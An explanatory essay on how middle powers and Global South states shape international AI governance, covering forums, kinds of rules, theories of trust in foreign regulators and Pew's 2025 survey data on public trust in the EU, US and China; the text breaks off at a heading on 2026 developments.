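# How countries outside the major AI powers shape international AI governance, and why their trust in foreign regulators matters

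## The countries, the forums and the rules

International AI governance is the set of laws, agreements, technical standards and trade controls that governments use to try to steer how companies develop artificial intelligence and how people use it. UN News (2026) reported that companies in the United States and China build almost all of the leading general-purpose models. A small group of mostly wealthy governments wrote the best-known early rules for those models. Most countries have done neither, though their citizens use the same chatbots and their ministries buy the same software. Decisions about what is safe to release, and to whom, are usually made abroad.

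Countries outside the major AI powers still affect how AI is governed, because they can sign rules that others wrote, copy them into their own law, enforce them or ignore them. A safety rule that much of the world ignores leaves gaps. A government's choice may depend on trust, meaning whether it expects a regulator in Washington, Beijing or Brussels to be competent and fair and to consider its interests. How much trust explains these choices is an open question.

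### The major AI powers and the European Union

The simplest measure of who leads in AI is compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run the models. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts who assess evidence for governments, the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025. China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. The gap in models is narrower. By the count the panel used, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Private firms built 91% of these models, so companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release, even in the two leading states.

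The compute shares are uncertain because they come from a dataset that covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025 (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI). They also count computers by where they are located, not by who uses them, and a firm in Nairobi can rent time on a cluster in Virginia. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) uses customs records instead and estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. By that estimate, all other countries together received more compute than China did. China therefore ranks beside the United States more because of its models than its hardware, since no third country comes close to building as many notable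 models.

The European Union leads in neither. Germany and France were once leading hosts of high-performance computing, but Epoch AI now finds them marginal among AI clusters. The Dutch company ASML does dominate the market for the most advanced chip-making machines, a critical part of the supply chain. But the EU's influence on AI governance comes from its market and its laws. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that place AI systems on the European market, wherever they are headquartered. A developer that wants European customers has to comply, and may find it cheaper to sell one compliant product everywhere than to maintain two. Foreign legislators may also borrow the Act's text. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of European rules the "Brussels Effect".

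For these reasons the EU, like the United States and China, counts as a great-power regulator, meaning a power whose AI rules affect people who had no part in making them. Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the EU's reach pushes developing countries to conform to frameworks that often overlook their priorities. They also point to concerns that European rules may fit poorly in countries with different social norms, economies and capacity for enforcement.

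### Middle powers, the Global South and the G77

Three overlapping labels describe most of the remaining states. One is "middle power", a state that has significant diplomatic, economic or technical influence but does not lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Canada, South Korea, India and Brazil are examples.

"Global South" is a looser term for developing countries. Okolo and Raji prefer "Global Majority", meaning countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been treated as racial minorities. Neither term has a membership list, unlike the Group of 77 (G77), the negotiating bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. The G77 began in 1964 with 77 states, now has more than 130, and usually speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". China therefore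 negotiates alongside the developing countries in New York, while the United States, the other major AI power, does not.

Many states fit more than one description. India and Brazil are middle powers that also belong to the Global South and the G77. Singapore and Saudi Arabia are high-income G77 members, and both have published their own AI governance principles. Chile and Costa Rica belong to both the G77 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income economies.

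The overlaps matter because countries that share a label can be in very different circumstances. Saudi Arabia can afford to buy large data centres, while Okolo and Raji cite figures showing that only 27% of people in low-income countries have access to the internet. Two governments that vote together in the G77 may therefore want quite different things from an AI rule. But both lack the means to check the technology for themselves. The United Nations panel concluded that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or to take a meaningful part in governing them.

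### The forums

Several institutions make the rules for AI. Governments have added AI to the agendas of existing organisations and created new frameworks for AI alone. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) traces both developments across the UN system and beyond. Companies and civil society groups take part in many of these frameworks, but in Natorski's account states still decide what goes on the agenda and what the final text commits them to.

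Two of the newest groups formed around the major AI powers. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

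| Forum | Members | Founded | Does its output on AI bind states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 193 states | 1945; first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 | No. General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States; the EU also attends | 1975 | No |
| OECD | 38 mostly high-income states (2025) | 1961 | No. Its AI Principles of 2019 are a recommendation |
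| AI summit series | No fixed membership; the host country invites | 2023, at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (China-led) | 29 signatories, among them Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia | Agreement signed July 2026 | The agreement sets up the organisation; the aims reported at the signing are general |
| Pax Silica (US-led) | 24 signatories, among them Argentina, Chile, Germany, Kazakhstan and the EU | December 2025 | No |

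Kazakhstan appears in both of the last two rows, so joining one power's grouping has not ruled out joining the other's. A forum's purpose can also change while its membership stays much the same. The summit series began in 2023 as a meeting on AI safety, but by the 2025 Paris meeting the hosts had replaced "safety" in the title with "action". Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, reports that many attendees thought the Paris meeting was closer to a trade show than to a forum on managing AI.

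International forums have produced few binding rules on AI, partly because of the positions of the United States and China. Analysts at Chatham House, a research institute in London, argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own AI industry through international agreements when it could regulate at home if it chose to. They also argue that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. At least one of the two countries, and probably both, would have to change position to make an enforceable agreement possible.

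### What counts as a rule

The instruments that come out of these forums, and out of national capitals, differ a good deal in force.

Binding law carries legal obligations and usually penalties. The EU's AI Act is the most prominent example. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, also has a convention on AI and human rights, a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. Binding law can still be delayed. Tanner and colleagues note that in 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, while the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August as planned.

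Voluntary commitments, such as G7 declarations and summit statements, depend on reputation and goodwill. Much of US domestic AI policy is also voluntary. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 sets up a framework under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licensing requirement. Non-binding documents are also common among countries still building their capacity to regulate. Okolo and Raji found that about 13 African countries had introduced AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, and they describe the African Union's 2024 continental strategy as guidance that could prepare the way for a binding regional instrument.

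Technical standards specify how to test, measure or document a system. Engineers, companies and national representatives write them in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert advisory body to the United Nations Secretary-General, reports that the main international bodies had 3 AI-related standards in 2018 and 117 by mid-2024. The advisers also warned that these bodies had no agreed definitions of common terms such as "fairness" and "safety". A standard is normally optional, but a law or a purchasing contract can make it a condition of sale. Countries without experts to send to the technical committee that writes a standard deal with the committee's choices only once they have become requirements.

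Export controls restrict the sale of strategic goods to foreign buyers. They bind the exporter, and the buyer's government has no vote on them. In January 2026 the United States began to review licences case by case for sales to China of certain AI chips, up to the performance of NVIDIA's H200. The Institute for Progress estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) that the change could permit exports of up to one million chips. Such decisions also matter to third countries. NVIDIA, an American company, holds 80% or more of the world market for AI chip design by the UN panel's figures, so US licensing rules can determine which chips data centres in Asia or Africa may use.

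### Seven states in everything, 118 in nothing

The best-known figure on who takes part in making these rules also comes from the United Nations advisory body's 2024 report. Its authors took seven initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 member states had endorsed each one:

- the OECD's AI Principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
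- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

Seven states, the members of the G7, were party to all seven initiatives. Another 68 were party to at least one, and 118 were party to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia and Pacific group, and 25 of the 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean group. None were from the group made up of Western Europe and similar states, such as Canada and Australia.

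The choice of initiatives shaped the result. Because the sample included a statement by G7 ministers, only G7 members could score seven out of seven, and we can learn little else from the number of countries that did. The advisers acknowledged leaving out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, all from bodies where nearly every state has a seat. The count also doesn't measure power, since China is not among the seven countries with full scores despite its clear influence. The 118 is harder to attribute to the choice of initiatives, because those states had endorsed none of seven quite different ones and the regional pattern is stark.

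The figure describes the middle of 2024, however, and later publications still use it in the present tense, including the UN scientific panel's report of July 2026, which attributes it to the UN's trade and development agency. Within days of that report's release, all 193 member states had a place at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. The scientific panel has members from all five UN regions. Developing countries are also among the founding members of the Shanghai organisation, and several Latin American governments have joined Pax Silica.

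This does not show that these states now have much say. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, judged in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that more than 100 countries had no meaningful voice in AI governance, even though India and the African Union had played an active part in that year's Paris summit. The Geneva meeting had much wider attendance than anything in the 2024 sample, but it produced no binding rule, and the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

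## What it means to trust a foreign regulator, and why it might matter

Most governments have to decide how to respond to AI rules that others wrote, for a technology they cannot fully check themselves. Suppose Ghana's health ministry wants to buy an American diagnostic system that a regulator in Brussels has already assessed. The ministry can accept the assessment, pay for its own, or go without the system. If it accepts, it relies on officials whom Ghana did not appoint and cannot dismiss. Regulatory trust is the willingness to rely on a regulator in this way because you expect it to be competent, fair and mindful of your interests.

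### Ability, goodwill and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), an influential paper in management research, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control that party. The paper separates trust from the beliefs that lead to it. Earlier researchers had proposed as many as ten such beliefs, which the paper reduces to ability, benevolence and integrity.

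Ability means competence in a particular field. A regulator may have a good record on data protection but no staff who can test a frontier model, so trusting its privacy rulings gives little reason to trust its AI rulings.

Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do you good, apart from any profit to itself. A foreign regulator shows benevolence by taking account of people who have no vote in its country. American officials reviewing a model that is good at finding software flaws, for example, would do this by considering hospitals in Nairobi as well as banks in New York.

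Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting party accepts. It includes consistency, but someone who consistently puts profit first doesn't earn trust by doing so. It also includes matching actions to words. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most countries. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of openly released AI models, notes that the announcement came before the compliance date. A government that disliked the rule may have welcomed the decision, but it also learned how quickly American policy can change.

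Mayer and colleagues treated each of these as a matter of degree, and a regulator can score high on one and low on another. They expected integrity to count most early in a relationship, when the parties know each other mainly by reputation, and goodwill to count more as they gain direct experience. If that holds for states, other countries would at first judge a new AI regulator largely by its home country's general record. Mayer and colleagues also thought that some parties are more willing than others to trust a party they know nothing about. A country with a long history of foreign rule may be wary of any outside regulator, however well that regulator behaves.

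The model describes two people in an organisation rather than two states. *Going global* (Ruzicka and Keating, 2015), a review of research on trust in international relations, argues that the international environment differs in structure from the personal and domestic relations that most trust researchers have studied. An employee who feels cheated can often go to a manager or a court, but a state usually has nowhere comparable to go.

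It helps to say who trusts whom to do what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes trust as generally a relation with three terms: A trusts B to do X. "Brazil trusts Europe" is too vague to test, but it could be possible to test whether Brazil's data protection authority trusts the European Commission's AI Office to judge if a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

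### Reliance, liking and legitimacy

People rely on alarm clocks without trusting them. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people react to failure. Someone who merely relied is disappointed, while someone who trusted can feel betrayed. Monitoring also distinguishes the two, because the more one party checks and constrains another, the less it is trusting them. This matters for AI agreements because verification can replace trust. A government that could test every model itself would have little need to trust Washington or Beijing, but few governments can.

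Philosophers disagree about whether trust depends on the other party's motive. On one view, trusting someone just means judging that the risk of relying on them is low. Baier thought that trust requires an expectation of goodwill. Russell Hardin's account suits states better. He held that a party is trustworthy if it wants to maintain the relationship and therefore treats the other's interests as part of its own. A regulator might protect foreigners because it will later want their markets or their votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such a party can still neglect the other's interests when the other will never notice. This is a serious problem with AI because countries that buy these systems often cannot see how they work or fail.

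The goodwill that matters for trust in a regulator is closer to conscientiousness than to friendly feeling. A government can have warm relations with the United States and still doubt American export-control officials, so polls on how favourably people view a country don't measure regulatory trust.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes normative legitimacy, in which an institution has the right to rule, from sociological legitimacy, in which people widely believe that it does. The sociological sense is the useful one for explaining how states behave. On the paper's account, a government that accepts an institution's authority has a reason to follow its rules that does not depend on liking each rule. Trust, by contrast, gives a government reason to expect that a rule is sound. A government could consider American testers the best in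 the world and still deny that any American agency may decide what its citizens can use, or it could accept the authority of a United Nations body whose technical judgement it doubted.

Other scholars use "legitimacy" more broadly. In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman defined it to cover conduct that people see as "desirable, proper, or appropriate". He included a "pragmatic" form based on the audience's self-interest, alongside a moral form and one based on people taking an institution for granted. *Organizational Legitimacy* (2016), by Deephouse, Bundy, Suchman and colleagues, supported dropping "desirable" because it invited confusion with status and reputation. Buchanan and Keohane go further and hold that legitimacy cannot be reduced to self-interest. Their narrower usage is more helpful for AI rules because, under the broader one, a state that only wants European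 customers could count as finding the EU legitimate, just as a state that accepts the EU's authority would.

### Three kinds of doubtful regulator

A government might think that American officials understand frontier models better than anyone, but also that they write their rules to preserve an American lead. It can predict what those officials will do without trusting them. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees know exactly what to expect, so they keep quiet. Similarly, this government might hide a serious AI accident if it expected a report to lead to tighter controls. It could still adopt an American test for biological-weapons risk, because it fears a pandemic as much as the Americans do. Such cooperation doesn't require trust, but it may end where the two countries' interests diverge.

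A regulator may have good intentions but few means, such as a small international body without engineers or access to the models. A government might vote for that body's budget and accept its right to set rules, but it would be reckless to put a model into hospitals on the body's word. Mayer and his colleagues point out that a well-meaning adviser who lacks ability can do real damage, as a mistaken safety clearance would. Wider consultation would not give the body the staff and access it needs.

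The last case is a state that copies the EU's AI Act so that its companies can keep selling in Europe. It may consider the Act a poor fit and deny that the EU has any right to set rules for it. Buchanan and Keohane describe a similar position at the World Trade Organization, where weak democracies can hardly be said to join voluntarily because staying out would be so costly. The state's law looks the same as that of a state that trusts the EU, but it may enforce that law differently. European authorities can check products that arrive on their market, but they can see much less of what a company does with AI in its own country. Buchanan and Keohane also expect support based on moral reasons to be more stable, since interests shift and threats lose credibility. That is a reason to want more than compliance, although access to a very large market can keep a state compliant for a long time.

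### Publics and governments

A country's public and its government can disagree about a foreign regulator. Ordinary people mostly judge it from news and general reputation. Officials can consult lawyers, diplomats and sometimes technical staff, but they also want to attract investors and protect alliances. For example, the public might welcome European rules on chatbots while the trade ministry lobbies against them.

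Public distrust can limit what a government does. Buchanan and Keohane note that mass protests against the World Trade Organization disrupted its meetings and made it politically damaging for governments to support its policies. Aaron Hoffman, in *Building Trust*, argues that governments entering international agreements fear domination by outsiders and competition from political rivals at home. He says trusting relationships emerge when an agreement guarantees governments a voice in joint decisions and includes concessions that can calm domestic opponents. A minister might have full confidence in a foreign testing agency and still refuse to recognise its results, because the opposition would call recognition a surrender of sovereignty.

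Political leaders probably influence public trust too, because few voters follow AI regulation closely and they may judge a foreign rule by what their leaders say about it. For both reasons, a survey of public trust is weak evidence of what a state will do. It is likely to be most informative where a rule has become a political issue and voters can punish the government for its choice.

### The argument for earning trust

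The case that all this matters for AI safety has four premises:

1. Some AI risks cross borders, so a safety rule fails if enough states stay outside it.
2. Those states have real choices. They can adopt the rule, dilute it, ignore it, or turn to another supplier.
3. Their choice depends partly on the motives they perceive behind the rule.
4. That perception responds to how the regulator makes and applies the rule.

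If this is right, a regulator that wants its safety rules to work has a practical reason to earn trust, even if it feels no duty towards foreigners. But the argument is mostly about goodwill and integrity. A state may also reject a rule because it thinks the regulator is incompetent, and better motives would not change its mind.

States seem to have some choice. The African Union's AI strategy shares some language with the EU's AI Act, but Okolo and Raji show that it sorts risks differently, giving separate attention to environmental harm and to African values. Such changes may weaken a rule or make it fit better. Competition between suppliers gives states more choice. The US government's AI Action Plan supports exports of complete AI systems to allies, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, while China promotes its own technology abroad. A country can also use open-weight models, whose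 developers publish the weights for anyone to download, in case it loses access to models that companies run on their own servers. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), written after news that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, warns that the open-weight and company-run models a dependent state uses may both fall under the same foreign jurisdiction.

Under the third premise, motives matter "partly", so markets, money and alliances can matter too. The premise is false if a government would treat two equally costly rules alike despite believing that one comes from a regulator trying to prevent accidents and the other from a regulator protecting its own country's companies. Sceptics argue that governments choose according to their interests, then complain about a regulator's motives to justify the choice.

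The fourth premise has some experimental support from outside AI. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. They randomly assigned respondents to groups to test how qualities of the UN Security Council, the UN climate convention and the International Monetary Fund affected people's views of each organisation's legitimacy. Both how an organisation made decisions and what it achieved mattered. Fewer qualities mattered for the climate body than for the Monetary Fund, so the results may not all apply to AI. The experiment also measured the public's views of organisations with many member states. It is weaker evidence about how a ministry views a single foreign power, because the ministry may infer that power's motives from decades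 of rivalry, whatever procedure the power now follows.

### Would a deal between the United States and China be enough?

The objection to the first premise is that very few countries matter. The United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute and build most of its notable models. If dangerous systems can come only from a few companies in these two countries, the two governments can regulate them whether or not a country like Peru trusts either government.

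*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) partly follows this reasoning. It is a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. The United States and China would be the initial members of its governing council, and the paper favours a small number of parties so that the agreement can adapt quickly. But the two countries would also need assurance that nobody else was advancing towards such a system, so the plan has them lead a coalition of states that would help carry it out.

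The two governments' actual arrangement is much more modest. At a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with talks due in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, later outlined exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, but the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). As of 17 November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). So the objection assumes a stronger deal than the two countries have made, but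 it still deserves an answer because they might make one.

Open-weight models are the most obvious difficulty. Once people abroad have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back or see how they use it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the United States does not restrict exports of open-weight models, so Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss are available worldwide, and Chinese models also circulate freely. China's safety rules would not cover the use of its models abroad. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* explains that these rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in China, and exclude research and internal use.

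But the US and China could address much of this at the source by agreeing that their companies will not publish the weights of the most dangerous models. That would leave only the models already in circulation and those from other countries. At present, both lean toward open release. The US AI Action Plan supports open-weight models, and the chair's statement at China's World AI Conference in July 2026 endorsed responsible international open-source development. As long as that continues, other governments will have to deal within their own borders with many of the risks from capable models.

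Some third countries have a more direct role because they host data centres. A minority of the world's AI compute sits outside the United States and China. The US government has considerable power over this hardware, because it can attach conditions to exports of American chips and regulate the American companies that run many foreign data centres. However, it cannot normally send inspectors into a data centre abroad without the host country's consent. If a treaty limited large training runs, the host's cooperation would help to show whether anyone was breaking the limit. This role is open only to the fairly small group of states that have large data centres.

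Misuse could involve almost any country. When a company runs a model on its own servers, its safeguards can protect people everywhere, and a US-China deal could make those safeguards stronger. But that deal would not help much against a criminal group that runs a downloaded model on rented computers in a third country, where local police would have to investigate under local law. Chesterman also expects companies to seek out more permissive jurisdictions. One such jurisdiction might be enough to create this risk, because a firm there could sell access to a model without safeguards to customers around the world.

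The last reply is that frontier development will not stay in two countries. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that developers have already reached frontier capability without huge spending on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The claim is contested, and the concentration of notable models in two countries is a reason for caution. But newcomers can matter without reaching the frontier. As chips and training methods improve, a model with any given ability tends to become cheaper to build. If a model with a certain level of skill in biology is dangerous, it will still be dangerous when dozens of countries can afford to build one, even if the leading companies are far ahead by then.

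The first premise therefore holds for some risks but not others. An enforceable deal between the United States and China, with help from the main data-centre hosts, might cover most of the danger from the largest training runs today, and Peru's trust would matter little to it. But the two powers already depend on other governments to deal with the misuse of models that people can copy and run anywhere, and they will depend on them more if dangerous abilities become cheaper to reproduce.

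## How far publics trust the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI

The most detailed evidence on public trust in foreign AI regulators comes from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), which reports results for 25 countries from Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults between 8 January and 26 April 2025, using a nationally representative sample in each country. In late March, it asked 3,605 Americans the same questions about trust.

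Pew asked people how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". They could answer a lot, some, not too much or none at all, or say they were not sure. The table shows the median for each answer, which is the middle country's figure when all 25 are ranked.

| Regulator | A lot of trust or some trust | A lot of trust | Not too much trust or none | Not sure |
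|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 17% | 32% | 12% |
| European Union | 53% | 12% | 34% | 15% |
| United States | 37% | 10% | 48% | 11% |
| China | 27% | 8% | 60% | 13% |

Far more people trusted the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China, and almost as many trusted it as trusted their own country. But in the typical country few people had a lot of trust in the EU, the United States or China, and the median shares who did were only four percentage points apart. The EU's lead came mostly from people who had "some" trust in it. Strong trust was much more common in Nigeria, where 47% of people had a lot of trust in the United States and 44% in China.

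### Reading the medians

In the median country, trust in the EU to regulate AI is only 4 points higher than trust in the United States. This figure comes from subtracting within each country and then taking the middle result. The difference between the two overall medians, 53% for the EU and 37% for the United States, is 16 points, but those medians come from different countries. The 53% is from South Korea, where even more people (58%) trusted the United States. The 37% is the share who trusted the United States in Greece, Poland and the United Kingdom.

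The choice of countries also helps the EU. Nine of the 25 are EU members, so their respondents were rating a body their own country belongs to. Poushter and colleagues report that median trust in the EU was 54% among members and 48% among non-members. The 48% is sensitive to which countries are included, because none of the 16 non-members had a figure between 44% and 53%. Without the United States, whose respondents were comparing the EU with their own country, the non-member median rises to 53%.

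The remaining 15 countries, which are outside both the EU and the United States, matter most here. Their median trust was 53% for the EU and 41% for the United States. Yet in eight of the 15, more people trusted the United States than the EU, and the median gap within countries was 4 points in favour of the United States. Several of these gaps are small enough to be sampling error. Overall, the 15 countries seem about evenly divided between the EU and the United States, though some had strong preferences. Australians favoured the EU by 29 points, and Indians favoured the United States by 20.

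Medians across countries also give Greece the same weight as India, which has more than a hundred times as many people. They therefore don't measure what share of the world's population trusts the EU, the United States or China to regulate AI.

The same ranking appears in Stanford University's AI Index Report 2026, a widely cited annual collection of data on AI. The report uses Pew's 2025 figures for this ranking, as dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI* shows, so it is not an independent finding.

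### Trust in the Global South

In the nine middle-income countries in Pew's 2025 survey, the United States had the highest median trust to regulate AI of the three powers, and China came close to the EU.

| Country | Trust own country | Trust EU | Trust US | Trust China | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 33% | 31% | 35% | 39% | 28% |
| Brazil | 36% | 26% | 35% | 32% | 30% |
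| India | 89% | 44% | 64% | 27% | 35% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 58% | 54% | 64% | 43% |
| Kenya | 54% | 58% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
| Mexico | 50% | 35% | 24% | 38% | 27% |
| Nigeria | 46% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 32% |
| South Africa | 64% | 42% | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| Turkey | 60% | 36% | 23% | 32% | 25% |
| *Median of these nine* | 54% | 42% | 50% | 39% | 32% |
| *Median of the 15 high-income countries other than the US* | 55% | 54% | 35% | 22% | 10% |

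These figures are evidence against the idea that the Global South distrusts the great powers. Trust in the United States was higher in Nigeria, India and Kenya than in any rich country except Israel, where it was 70%. Distrust of the United States was most common in France (71%), Australia (67%) and Turkey (66%), while only 11% of Nigerians distrusted it. More people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia. Elsewhere, trust in China exceeded distrust by a couple of points at most, if at all.

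People could trust both the United States and China. Nigerians gave the two the same rating, and trusted all three foreign powers more than their own country. Kenyans also trusted all three more than their own country, but by smaller margins. Indians trusted the United States much more than China, their neighbour and rival. They trusted their own country most, with 71% having "a lot" of trust in India to regulate AI.

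The idea fits Latin America better. No more than 39% of people in Argentina, Brazil or Mexico trusted any of the three powers, and the EU did worst in Argentina and Brazil. But Argentines and Brazilians hardly trusted their own countries more, so their doubts may be about government in general. Low trust sometimes reflected uncertainty as well as distrust. Argentines were split almost equally between trusting the EU (31%), distrusting it (35%) and being unsure (34%). In Brazil, 48% distrusted the EU and 26% trusted it. Mexicans distrusted the United States most, at 60%.

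So the "Global South" has no single attitude toward foreign regulators. Judging by trust alone, adopting an American safety standard would probably meet little public resistance in Nigeria but might meet a good deal in Mexico. People's trust in their own government also matters, because they usually encounter a foreign rule after their own country has made it law. In 10 of the 15 countries outside the EU and the United States, people trusted their own country more than any of the three powers, though sometimes by only a point or two.

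The high African figures should be interpreted cautiously. Almost half of Kenyans said they had heard nothing at all about AI, and only 12% had heard a lot. Awareness rises steeply with national income across the 25 countries (a correlation of 0.81). Yet 80% of Kenyans gave an opinion of the United States as a regulator, so some must have done so without having heard of AI, let alone compared the EU's AI Act with American policy. The interview method may also have raised the figures, because some people give more courteous answers in person. Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries but used the telephone or an online panel in every rich country except Israel. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pew found very little trust in the United States in face-to-face interviews in Mexico and Turkey.

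### A regulator or a country?

Pew asked mainly about competence. A South African who thought American officials were capable but self-interested could truthfully say that she has a lot of trust in the United States to regulate AI "effectively". We therefore learn little from the answers about how people see regulators' motives, on which the argument for earning trust depends. The question also leaves unclear whom the regulation is supposed to protect. Some people may have judged whether the US government can control AI inside the United States, rather than whether their own country should rely on its decisions.

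Pew's breakdowns suggest that people's trust in each power to regulate AI reflected their general opinion of it. In every country outside the United States, people with a favourable view of the United States were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view trusted it, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable one. The same pattern held for China in all 25 countries and for the EU in nearly all. Among Poles, 61% of those who liked the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those who did not.

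Trust also varied with political ideology. In 15 countries, people on the right trusted the United States more than people on the left did. The gap was largest in Australia, where 53% of people on the right trusted it, compared with 15% on the left. People on the left were often more trusting of the EU than people on the right. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trusted it, compared with 61% on the right. Pew ran the survey as Donald Trump's second term began, so many people were probably judging his administration rather than American AI policy. In Turkey, people on the left trusted the United States more than people on the right did, by 30% to 16%. This suggests that the effect of ideology depends on what the United States represents in a country's own politics.

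In 19 countries, younger adults trusted China to regulate AI more than older adults did. In Spain, 54% of people under 35 trusted it, against 21% of those aged 50 and over. But young people in most countries like China more in general, so the age gap in trust may reflect that broader opinion.

People who were excited about AI tended to trust every regulator more, which is harder to explain by their liking a particular country. Among Brazilians, 58% of those more excited than concerned about AI trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30% of those more concerned. The corresponding figures were 56% and 32% for Mexicans' trust in China, and 62% and 30% for Greeks' trust in the EU. Perhaps people who expect AI to go well think regulators have an easy job, or perhaps some people are more optimistic about both AI and regulators.

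*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found a similar spillover in attitudes to military AI. In January 2026, an Ipsos survey asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The best predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society in general. The authors argue that people who know little about military technology fall back on more familiar beliefs. Few people know much about foreign AI regulators either, so they may well rely on familiar beliefs to judge them too.

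Jungherr and colleagues also asked how far people trusted China, Russia and the United States to "behave responsibly in the world". This question is closer to integrity and goodwill than Pew's, though it is not about regulation. They had expected people who distrusted the major powers to be more supportive of military AI, because the world would seem more threatening to them. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive, but in the United Kingdom, so were people who *trusted* the United States. Trust in a great power can therefore raise or lower support for military AI, depending on whether people see that power as an ally or a threat. We can't tell from the study how this works in poorer countries, because besides China it covered only Taiwan, the United States and six places in Europe.

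This bears on the fourth premise of the argument for earning trust, which holds that a regulator can change how others perceive its motives by making and applying rules differently. If public trust mostly reflects what people think of a country overall, a fairer procedure for AI rules would do little to improve it, and a trade war or a change of president could affect it much more.

The 2025 figures suggest this, but there are two reasons for caution. First, more than 40% of Turks with a favourable view of the United States did not say they trusted it to regulate AI, so liking a power was not always enough. Second, better-educated people in 19 countries were more likely to trust the EU as an AI regulator, by 67% to 49% in the United Kingdom. They may know more about the EU's rules and approve of them, as the fourth premise would predict, or they may just like the EU more. Pew compared groups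 on one characteristic at a time, so its figures can't separate these explanations.

Pew did not describe any rule or procedure to the people it surveyed. Most people may have only a general impression of a regulator until a specific rule affects them. What they learn about the rule could then replace that impression, or the impression could influence how they see the rule. Experiments that vary who makes a rule test this better than a poll can.

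### What changed in 2026

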